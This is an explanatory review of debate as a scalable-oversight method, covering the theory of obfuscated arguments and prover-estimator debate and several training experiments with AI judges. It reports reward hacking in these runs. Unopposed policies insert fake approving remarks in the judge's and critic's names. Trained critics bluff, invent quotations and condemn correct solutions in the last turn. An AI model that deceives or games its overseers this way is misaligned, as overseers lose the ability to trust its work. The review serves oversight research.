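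A simple illustration is RSA-2048, a huge number that a quick test shows to be composite but that is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater says it is prime, picks some number $X$, and claims that there are no factors below $X$ and none above it. The critic knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without knowing where a factor lies. More generally, if one step of a 1,024-step argument is wrong and the critic has to guess which half contains it at each of ten halvings, the critic reaches the bad step in one debate out of 1,024 on average.

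When a critic says that a long argument contains a mistake somewhere but can't show where, the argument may be flawed, or it may be correct and the critic dishonest. The judge sees much the same thing in both cases. Always ruling for the answerer would reward obfuscation, while always ruling for the critic would punish long correct arguments. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to spot the RSA trick, but they could not find a way to tell the physics arguments apart from honest ones.

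This removes the PSPACE guarantee for real models, because that guarantee relied on a critic with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Much expert knowledge may fail this test, since an expert can be justifiably confident after seeing thousands of cases without having an argument that a layperson could check line by line. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues similarly that even when an AI system's own version of an argument is short, the version people can check may be too long to produce.

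### Writing out every step

One reply is to have the answerer write out all of its work instead of splitting claims. In the 2023 protocol, which takes this approach, the critic then names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find a wrong step by going through the full record, which takes about as much work as the original task. The protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debaters and the judge.

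The theorem covers any task that takes $T$ steps, some of which require a person to judge a question of length $l$. With cross-examination, the honest debater wins with work on the order of $T\log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does work on the order of $l\log T$, and people answer a constant number of questions however large $T$ is. For a contract with 10,000 clauses, a person would have to look at only the one disputed clause.

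This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, but a second protocol allows for disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The answerer leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would find a clear flaw in that study. If the critic objects, a group of raters judges the study, and the answerer wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

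The second theorem also requires that if no human answer changes in probability by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final result changes by at most $K\delta$. The number of human answers needed grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves effort only when $K$ is small. Even then, a constant number of answers can be large. With $K=1$ and the constants printed in the paper, settling one dispute takes around 20 million samples of human judgment. Constants in proofs like this are usually loose, and the computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, so the theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of how much human judgment is needed.

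The larger restriction is that there must be a complete argument that people could check and that is short enough to write down. For a big software change, the answerer would have to explain how every piece of code works. The critic can then find the flaw because nothing is left out, but the debate can no longer skip most of the argument.

### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims and gave the critic an easier job. The answerer, called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one. In each round, the prover gains in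 proportion to the estimator's error if the prover named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims. One is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator says that exactly one of them is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, says 90% is too low, and a person checks it. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time out of ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average is

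$$0.9\times 0.1 - 0.1\times 0.9 = 0$$

The prover can gain an advantage only if it knows something about the subclaims that the estimator's numbers don't reflect, so it no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

The theorem depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. A split is $\rho$-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For example, if a conclusion needs the support of most published studies and two thirds support it, overturning it would require errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, $\rho$ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can add up to certain failure.

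An honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims and split them stably over $d$ levels earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover at all, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could. When everything is stable and answerable apart from rare exceptions, being right on nearly all questions is the prover's best policy against an estimator that responds well to it.

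These guarantees may be hard to use. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1, so training would have to detect a very small difference amid a lot of noise. The estimator's computation also grows by a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An argument that fails the stability condition loses even if it is correct, and a long proof fails it when any bad line would ruin the conclusion. In such cases, the protocol resolves Barnes and Christiano's dilemma by rejecting honest and dishonest arguments alike.

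The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that the same three then worked on with Brown-Cohen. The answerer marks each subclaim true or false. The critic can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise the critic draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

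If the answerer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim when fewer than half do, at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed. A random draw finds one of them about a quarter of the time, so the critic doesn't need to know where the flaw is. If the answerer instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error would reverse the result, so the critic objects that the result is too sensitive to errors. With $\rho=4$ over five levels, a false answer loses at least one debate in 1,024 on average, whereas expanding the whole tree of 99 subclaims per level would require visiting about 9.5 billion endpoints. Honesty is the best strategy here on every question and against any opponent, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers.

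### What training has to deliver

A winning honest strategy is of little use if training doesn't find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a small example with one yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. No reply can defeat the first argument, but the critic's reply to the second decides the verdict. One time in four, the answerer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the critic's reply then lets the wrong answer pass, the judge approves it and the answerer never has a reason to change.

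The critic's behaviour counts as optimal under the usual worst-case objective because it would lose every round against the first argument anyway. Lechner and colleagues fix this example by penalizing the critic only for losses it could have avoided. In another of their examples, opposed debaters can still be wrong half the time even with this change, while debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake.

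They also drop the assumption that the judge is always right. In ordinary learning from labels, $k$ wrong labels cause roughly $k$ extra mistakes. For debate, they construct problems where $k$ wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$, where $d$ is the number of mistakes made while learning with a perfect judge. Even a judge who is right nearly all the time may therefore not be accurate enough.

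*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it.

The judge has to be right about the final steps, and a model that stands in for the human judges has to imitate them accurately. Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic errors, such as a bias that most people share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that Anthropic's research agenda also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

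Training must also come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. Cycling or collusion between the copies could prevent this. Rewards that have stopped rising are only weak evidence of equilibrium, since training may have settled on a mediocre pair of policies.

Exploration is a separate requirement. A model could avoid trying certain strong counterarguments so that training never reinforces them. One proposed test is to hold the answerer fixed and train the critic further. If the answerer's reward then drops a lot, the earlier training had missed something. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get reliable guarantees of exploration and call this a major gap.

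They also assume that training continues while the agent is in use and that the setting can tolerate occasional errors. Their case doesn't cover questions that involve value judgments. They don't believe anyone could currently make a strong safety argument along these lines.

### How much outside judgment remains

The theorems show that an opponent can reduce the outside judgment needed to a small amount, but not to zero, because a judge who read nothing would have to give the same verdict for every input. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out the minimum for debaters with unlimited computing power. The answerer writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and the critic points to one. The judge reads the critic's pointer, the disputed output and its two inputs, which total about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. If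 the right answer depends on every one of $n$ input bits, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million input bits.

Checking a claim takes more human judgment when the debaters have realistic limits. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the critic and judge together must consult human judgment on the order of $\rho^d$ times to check a claim reliably. The critic can replace its share with predictions of what people would say, but those predictions have to be right. A method that needs fewer consultations would have to use information about human judgment beyond people's answers to individual questions.

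The proof that an honest prover wins in prover-estimator debate needs a person to judge the final subclaim. Before the last round, the rewards depend only on how well the estimator's probabilities fit with one another and with the prover's claims. Without that person's judgment, an estimator could stick to a false but consistent set of probabilities, and an honest prover would gain nothing by challenging them.

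## What happens when a model is trained by debating itself before a weaker judge?

Proofs about debate apply to players that already play well. Most of the evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces such players comes from three experiments published between 2024 and 2026. In each, a language model learned to win debates before an AI judge whose parameters stayed fixed. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the reward and used them afterwards to check how often the judge was right.

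### Debaters with an assigned side

The earliest experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, read the story. One had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

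Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 Turbo would have been a poor judge because it agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, even though the advocate was defending the right answer only half the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier experiments, then trained the debater by self-play. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. Direct preference optimization trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The model's win rate against versions of itself saved at other points in training rose from 31% before this training to 67% afterwards.

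The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the reward did not target accuracy and the copy defending the wrong answer was also learning to persuade. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant, a model that argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. After this training, the judge sided with the consultant in about half of cases, up from 36%, but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

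After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant quoted less, and nearly all the quotes in its second speech were repeated from its first. GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, agreed closely with the original judge about which versions of the debater were most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about the consultant (0.51). Some of what the consultant learned evidently worked only on the judge it trained against.

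Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from hearing the case for both answers, with refutation adding little. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, and 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches side by side, and to 77% in full debate, where each side could reply to the other. Debates with a single turn, which leave no room for a reply, did as well as debates with two.

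This experiment doesn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers, because the debaters defended whatever answers they were given. The judge's handicap was also unusually easy to fix. It lacked the text of a story, which quotations can supply, whereas a judge that can't follow a proof needs a different kind of help.

### A solver that picks its own answer

In the DeepMind experiment with the rewards $r$ and $1-r$, the answerer could choose any answer. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge alone solved about two thirds of them. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

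The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same policy. In the first, the judge read the solution without a critique, which is close to consultancy except that the policy chooses its own answer. The second was ordinary RLVR, which they treated as a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. They trained on half the problems and measured accuracy on the other half.

They also needed a way to see whether the judge was being fooled. The share of correct verdicts is misleading here, because if 70 answers out of 100 are right, a judge that accepts everything gets 70% of its verdicts right. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

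$$\text{MCC} = \frac{R_{+}W_{-} - R_{-}W_{+}}{\sqrt{(R_{+}+R_{-})(W_{+}+W_{-})(R_{+}+W_{+})(R_{-}+W_{-})}}$$

$R_{+}$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and $R_{-}$ is the number of right answers it rejects. $W_{+}$ and $W_{-}$ are the same counts for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. The table shows three invented judges evaluating the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right. For simplicity, each judge votes once on each answer.

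| Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Answerer's average reward | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10 | 0.75 | 85% | 0.63 |
| 68 | 27 | 0.95 | 71% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 45% | 0.13 |

The answerer's reward rises from 0.75 with the first judge to 0.95 with the second, although just as many answers are wrong, as happens when an answerer successfully flatters a judge. The critic misleads the third judge into rejecting most of the correct answers. The MCC drops in both cases, and Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking whichever player causes it.

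### The policy without an opponent

Without critiques of the solutions, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Accuracy on the held-out problems rose to 72.6% and then declined.

Most strikingly, the policy inserted remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic, as if they had already reviewed and approved the work. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was flawed.

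One late sample concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the secretary has typed the eighth by lunchtime, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy answered 128, the number of ways letters 1 to 7 could each be finished or still waiting. This count omits letter 9, which the secretary may have typed before lunch or may type at any point in the afternoon, and the correct answer is 704. After its calculation, the policy added approving comments in the names of the critic and the judge, one of which ends with "Easy win". The judge restated the faulty argument and accepted it.

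During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its parameters never changed. The policy had learned to write in a way that led the judge to check less.

These tricks also carried over easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the RLVR policy overfitted badly, earning much higher reward on training problems than on held-out ones. The gap was much smaller for policies trained with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn to exploit a judge from fairly few problems and then use the same exploit everywhere.

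The researchers tried two remedies that don't involve an opponent, and both did worse than training the policy with the judge alone. In one, they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, expecting a correct solution to make an incorrect one less convincing. The policy hacked this judge faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. In the other, they made the policy write in short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The researchers think the formatting left the policy less capacity for the mathematics.

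### What the critic changed

When training included a critic, the judge's MCC took much longer to decline. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. The policy no longer impersonated anyone, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

RLVR peaked at 77.3%. The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the unopposed policy, divided by the gain from having the answer key:

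$$\frac{0.7474-0.7263}{0.7730-0.7263}=\frac{0.0211}{0.0467}\approx 0.45$$

This 45% is a ratio of two small numbers, so small errors in either can change it substantially. The researchers give lower confidence limits of 73.7% for debate and 75.9% for RLVR. Substituting only the debate limit lowers the share to about 23%, while substituting only the RLVR limit raises it to about 66%. The RLVR figure comes from a single training run, compared with three runs without an opponent and four with one. Kenton and colleagues also report a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

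The researchers put more weight on the fact that accuracy stayed high under debate, probably rightly. The unopposed policy's 72.6% is its peak accuracy during training. Finding that peak requires correct answers to compare with, and anyone who had those would use RLVR instead. Anyone training without them would see only a rising reward and would probably continue past the peak. With debate, the developer doesn't have to guess when to stop. Debate does need more training to reach high accuracy, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two players stable and partly because only half of each batch trains the answerer.

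The critic sometimes did what it is supposed to do in theory. In one problem, the answerer had to find the minimum of an expression and gave a value of about 15.86. It had assumed that a certain sum could equal a lower bound it had calculated. In a short paragraph, the critic pointed out that the sum can never reach that bound, because the equation behind it would then have one real solution instead of the three that the problem requires. The judge worked through this argument and ruled against the answerer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the error would have been easy to miss.

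In another sample the solution was correct, but the critic accused the answerer of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection. Critics also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints won occasional votes but rarely a majority.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end, it rarely did so under either prompt, even the one that told it to confirm correct solutions.

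Training the critic alongside the answerer appears to matter. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without an opponent, and neither did runs in which the players could agree to a draw. However, in an experiment that selected the best of many sampled replies instead of training, optimizing the critic added little.

### Whether the players had stopped learning

A steady win rate in self-play can mean either that the answerer and the critic have both stopped improving or that they are improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues checked this with cross-play, which matches each player from one point in training against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later points. Later answerers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved until roughly 25%. After those points, neither player showed a consistent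 trend, and the researchers saw no clear sign of a cycle in which each new strategy loses to an old one.

This fits the accuracy curve, which also levelled off at around 40%. But the comparisons covered only 5% of training in either direction, so they could have missed a slow cycle. They also don't replace Buhl and colleagues' test, in which the critic trains further against a fixed answerer.

Kenton and colleagues did train critics against a frozen answerer, though with rewards based on the answer key. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The policy could therefore tell many good solutions from bad ones but had trouble persuading the judge. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may tend to stick to its initial judgment. Either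 would help explain why debate levelled off below RLVR, a result the researchers say they don't understand.

A protocol that is better in theory can also fail in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model in prover-estimator debate, which is designed to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Larger models stood in for the human who settles the last subclaim. The players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or fell into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But the trained models were very small, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about the protocol itself.

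### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The judge in the main experiment could solve most of the problems itself, so it didn't depend entirely on the debate. Kenton and colleagues weakened it by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. They then compared three versions of the game: one without a critic, one with a critic, and one with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the answerer.

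Each added turn helped the judge stay reliable, and the policy's accuracy also rose with each turn. With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a single critique. The rebuttal had not helped with the stronger judge, which was already performing well.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. The critic mostly bluffed in front of the weak judge. It invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the answerer had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid points were nearly always about copying mistakes. The rebuttals were just as emphatic and accused the critic of misrepresentation. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics after hearing both sides than after hearing the critic alone.

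A rebuttal gives the judge more information and also takes the last word away from the critic, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The bluffs may simply have worked less well once someone could point them out.

### Policies told to answer wrongly

Another set of runs tested whether the reward could overcome bad instructions. The prompt told the answerer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and reach a wrong final answer while convincing the judge that it was right. At first the policy obeyed, often clumsily. One solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later, with or without a critic, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy came close to that of policies with ordinary prompts. Kenton and colleagues think that giving a correct solution was the easier way to win. Without a critic, the policy then went on to hack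 the judge, as in the earlier runs.

In some runs with the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead the judge. Training didn't stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors or the judge from believing them, but the answerer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

These instructions applied to every problem, so every training example worked against them. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested a narrower instruction in September 2026. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer all multiple-choice questions wrongly, then trained it by debate. Throughout the debate training, the prompt included an instruction to keep answering wrongly only on health questions, which made up about 14% of each batch. Accuracy on other topics recovered most of the way to the original model's level. Accuracy on health questions recovered much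 more slowly, and the longer the debates were, the slower the recovery.

The failure came from poor transfer between topics, not from the judges, who usually noticed and penalized the deliberate mistakes. When Brown and colleagues trained only on the other topics, answers about health barely improved. When they repeated this training without the instruction, answers about health improved almost as much as the rest. In a run with equal numbers of both kinds of question, both recovered at the same rate. Debate training can apparently remove a bad habit when it includes enough examples of it, but a habit tied to rare situations may last a long time.

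A weak judge makes this worse. In a simpler test, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a critic to accept false health claims, then trained it with a simulated judge of adjustable reliability. When the judge always penalized accepting false claims, the critic was catching 74% of them near the end of training and still improving. A critic without the initial fine-tuning reached about 90%. The gap was wider when the judge was less reliable.

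### The critic that takes over

DeepMind's debate results all depend on a word limit. The researchers limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit hidden reasoning. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

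Under the restriction, the critic pointed to real mistakes when there were some, but it also wrote in capitals and told the judge to reject the solution because of a "catastrophic" flaw. At 150 words, it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though accuracy remained stable.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is tolerable because the critic exists only during training, and users of the finished model would see only the answerer's first solution. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's side regardless of guilt. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it attacks, while the answerer has to prepare for any possible attack. This makes the training conservative, since a solution has to be convincing enough to withstand the critic's attack.

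But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, and judges need the most help with subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They also say that, with current models and protocols, players trained by debate will by default learn to hack the judge unless the designer restrains them.

Someone has to find the right restraint, and the researchers had an answer key that showed them when accuracy was collapsing. A developer without an answer key would still notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but would find it harder to tell whether a critic that wins half of them is finding errors or inventing them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review these training experiments, which used only AI judges, and describe preventing the exploitation of judges as an open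 challenge. In their own tests, which involved no training, debates improved the accuracy of human judges, but most of the weaker AI judges had no comparable gain.

### Critics with more room and the last word

A separate team published a smaller experiment in July 2026, a month before DeepMind's. Its debating model was Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and its judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems. The team tried two-turn debates, with a solution and a critique, and four-turn debates, which added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both.

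Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ended up between consultancy and RLVR, as the team had expected. But about 50 training steps into the four-turn run, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by repeating that it was not a complete proof. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct and then denounce it in the final turn, when the answerer could no longer reply.

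The team also tried a copy of the debating model as judge. At the start, this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, and the accuracy curves for the different methods were hard to distinguish. It also rejected more correct solutions as training went on, but the increase was slower.

These results come from one random seed, so each curve is a single training run and luck could account for some of the differences. The team also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and did not compare the results with those from a fixed critic. The ordering of the methods is therefore tentative. The critic's behaviour is better supported, since it appeared with both judges and resembles what DeepMind saw before imposing word limits.

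A policy can improve while its judge gets worse. One explanation is that training compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The answerer loses most of its debates, but right solutions still get four times as much reward as wrong ones on average, so training still favours them. If the critic won every time, right and wrong solutions would get the same reward and the answerer would have no difference to learn from, which may partly explain why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's unrestricted runs. The answerer does more direct damage when it tricks the judge. If impersonating the judge gets a wrong solution accepted 98% of the time and an honest correct one is accepted 90% of the time, training favours the wrong solution.

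| | DeepMind experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination | Hardest two levels of MATH |
| Policy at the start | Solved just under two thirds | Had little left to learn, according to Kenton and colleagues |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debating model |
| Length limits | 50 to 150 words per critique; hidden reasoning unrestricted | 768 tokens for each passage, hidden reasoning included |
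| Last word | Critic, or answerer in runs with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Accuracy without an opponent | Peaked, then fell | Kept rising |
| Accuracy with an opponent | Peaked higher and held | Kept rising, above consultancy with the Llama judge |
| Judge with an opponent | Stayed reliable for much longer | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues point to the models' ability before training as a key difference. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems when given enough space to reason, and they suspect that the other team shortened its reasoning to leave it room to improve. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from learning to reason briefly. But the model's starting ability doesn't explain why the critic turned to abuse. Its looser length limit is a likelier cause. The Qwen critic had 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words, which is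 nearly four times the space of DeepMind's longest critiques.

The Qwen experiment could not test DeepMind's main finding because its unopposed policy never reached the stage at which accuracy falls, so an opponent had no decline to prevent. DeepMind's policy did reach that stage, and a tightly restricted critic kept accuracy from falling. The Qwen runs are more informative about what a critic learns when it can write at length and always speaks last. Neither team varied critique length and speaking order separately on the same problems, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the critic's power over the judge.

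## When does a weak judge learn anything from a critic?

During debate training, the answerer and the critic both change, and the judge's verdicts shift in response, so it is hard to tell what the critic contributes. A simpler experiment, with no training, is to give a fixed judge the same answers with and without a critique and count its mistakes. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not read the text under discussion, while Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found smaller gains when the judge could see everything. The second finding is more relevant here because a judge that scores mathematics or code during training usually can see everything.

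### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested that second case on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A strong model wrote a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed. The two then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the first model defended its solution with no critic.

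This critic was free to agree, because its instructions described a collaborative review that both sides could win. DeepMind's critic earned reward only when the judge voted against the answer. The experiment therefore measures the effect of fairly honest criticism on a judge when the critic has no reason to mislead.

The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1. Let $R_{+}$ and $R_{-}$ again be the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $W_{+}$ and $W_{-}$ the wrong ones. Then

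$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2R_{+}}{2R_{+}+R_{-}+W_{+}} + \frac{2W_{-}}{2W_{-}+R_{-}+W_{+}}\right)$$

The first fraction measures how well the judge picks out right answers, and the second measures how well it picks out wrong ones. A judge that accepts all 100 answers when 70 are right scores 0.41, because the second fraction is zero. A judge that accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.81.

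| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Verdicts that approve a wrong answer, consultancy → debate | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
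| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers, and the judge didn't start rejecting many more right ones. Approving wrong answers is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the policy for bad work. In the last two pairings, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

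A reader of the follow-up post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly split, even if it is guessing. The researchers checked this for the first pairing. Judges who guessed at random, with the same approval rates as in the two formats, would differ by only about one point in macro-F1, so guessing cannot explain nearly all of the 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points. The same reader complained that a critic who may agree is a "scaffolded grader" and that oversight research needs the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both kinds.

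### Checking an objection or copying it

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it.

All the debating models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this doesn't guarantee that the first condition holds. The critic's macro-F1 was slightly lower than the judge's in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points higher in the small Qwen pairing, so neither judge had much to gain from the criticism.

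One programming problem illustrates the second condition. The program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program accepted any requested total of $n$ or more. Without a critic, the Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem statement, tried one trivial case and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge made up a three-node test, saw that the tree's total was 5, more than requested, and rejected the program.

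The gpt-oss judge went wrong on a simpler problem. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that exact input. The judge then wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for zero, which it doesn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts for signs of checking, and nobody had compared its labels with a person's. The two conditions were also either both met or both unmet in all five pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the follow-up post, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. This was the biggest drop among the three pairings compared, even though this judge supposedly checked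 nearly everything. Critics tend to fail on hard problems, which judges also find hard, so some of the drop would have happened anyway. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably rubber-stamping much of the time.

If they are right, the first condition explains most of the judge's improvement. A judge that copies a better classifier becomes a better classifier. This improvement is real as long as the critic reports what it believes, but it is a poor foundation for training, where the critic's reward depends on the verdict and a judge that copies the critic would adopt whatever argument wins.

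### What the critic is compared with

The size of the gain depends a lot on how well the judge does alone. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts from the first pairing and changed only the judge and its instructions:

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
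| Qwen3.5 122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

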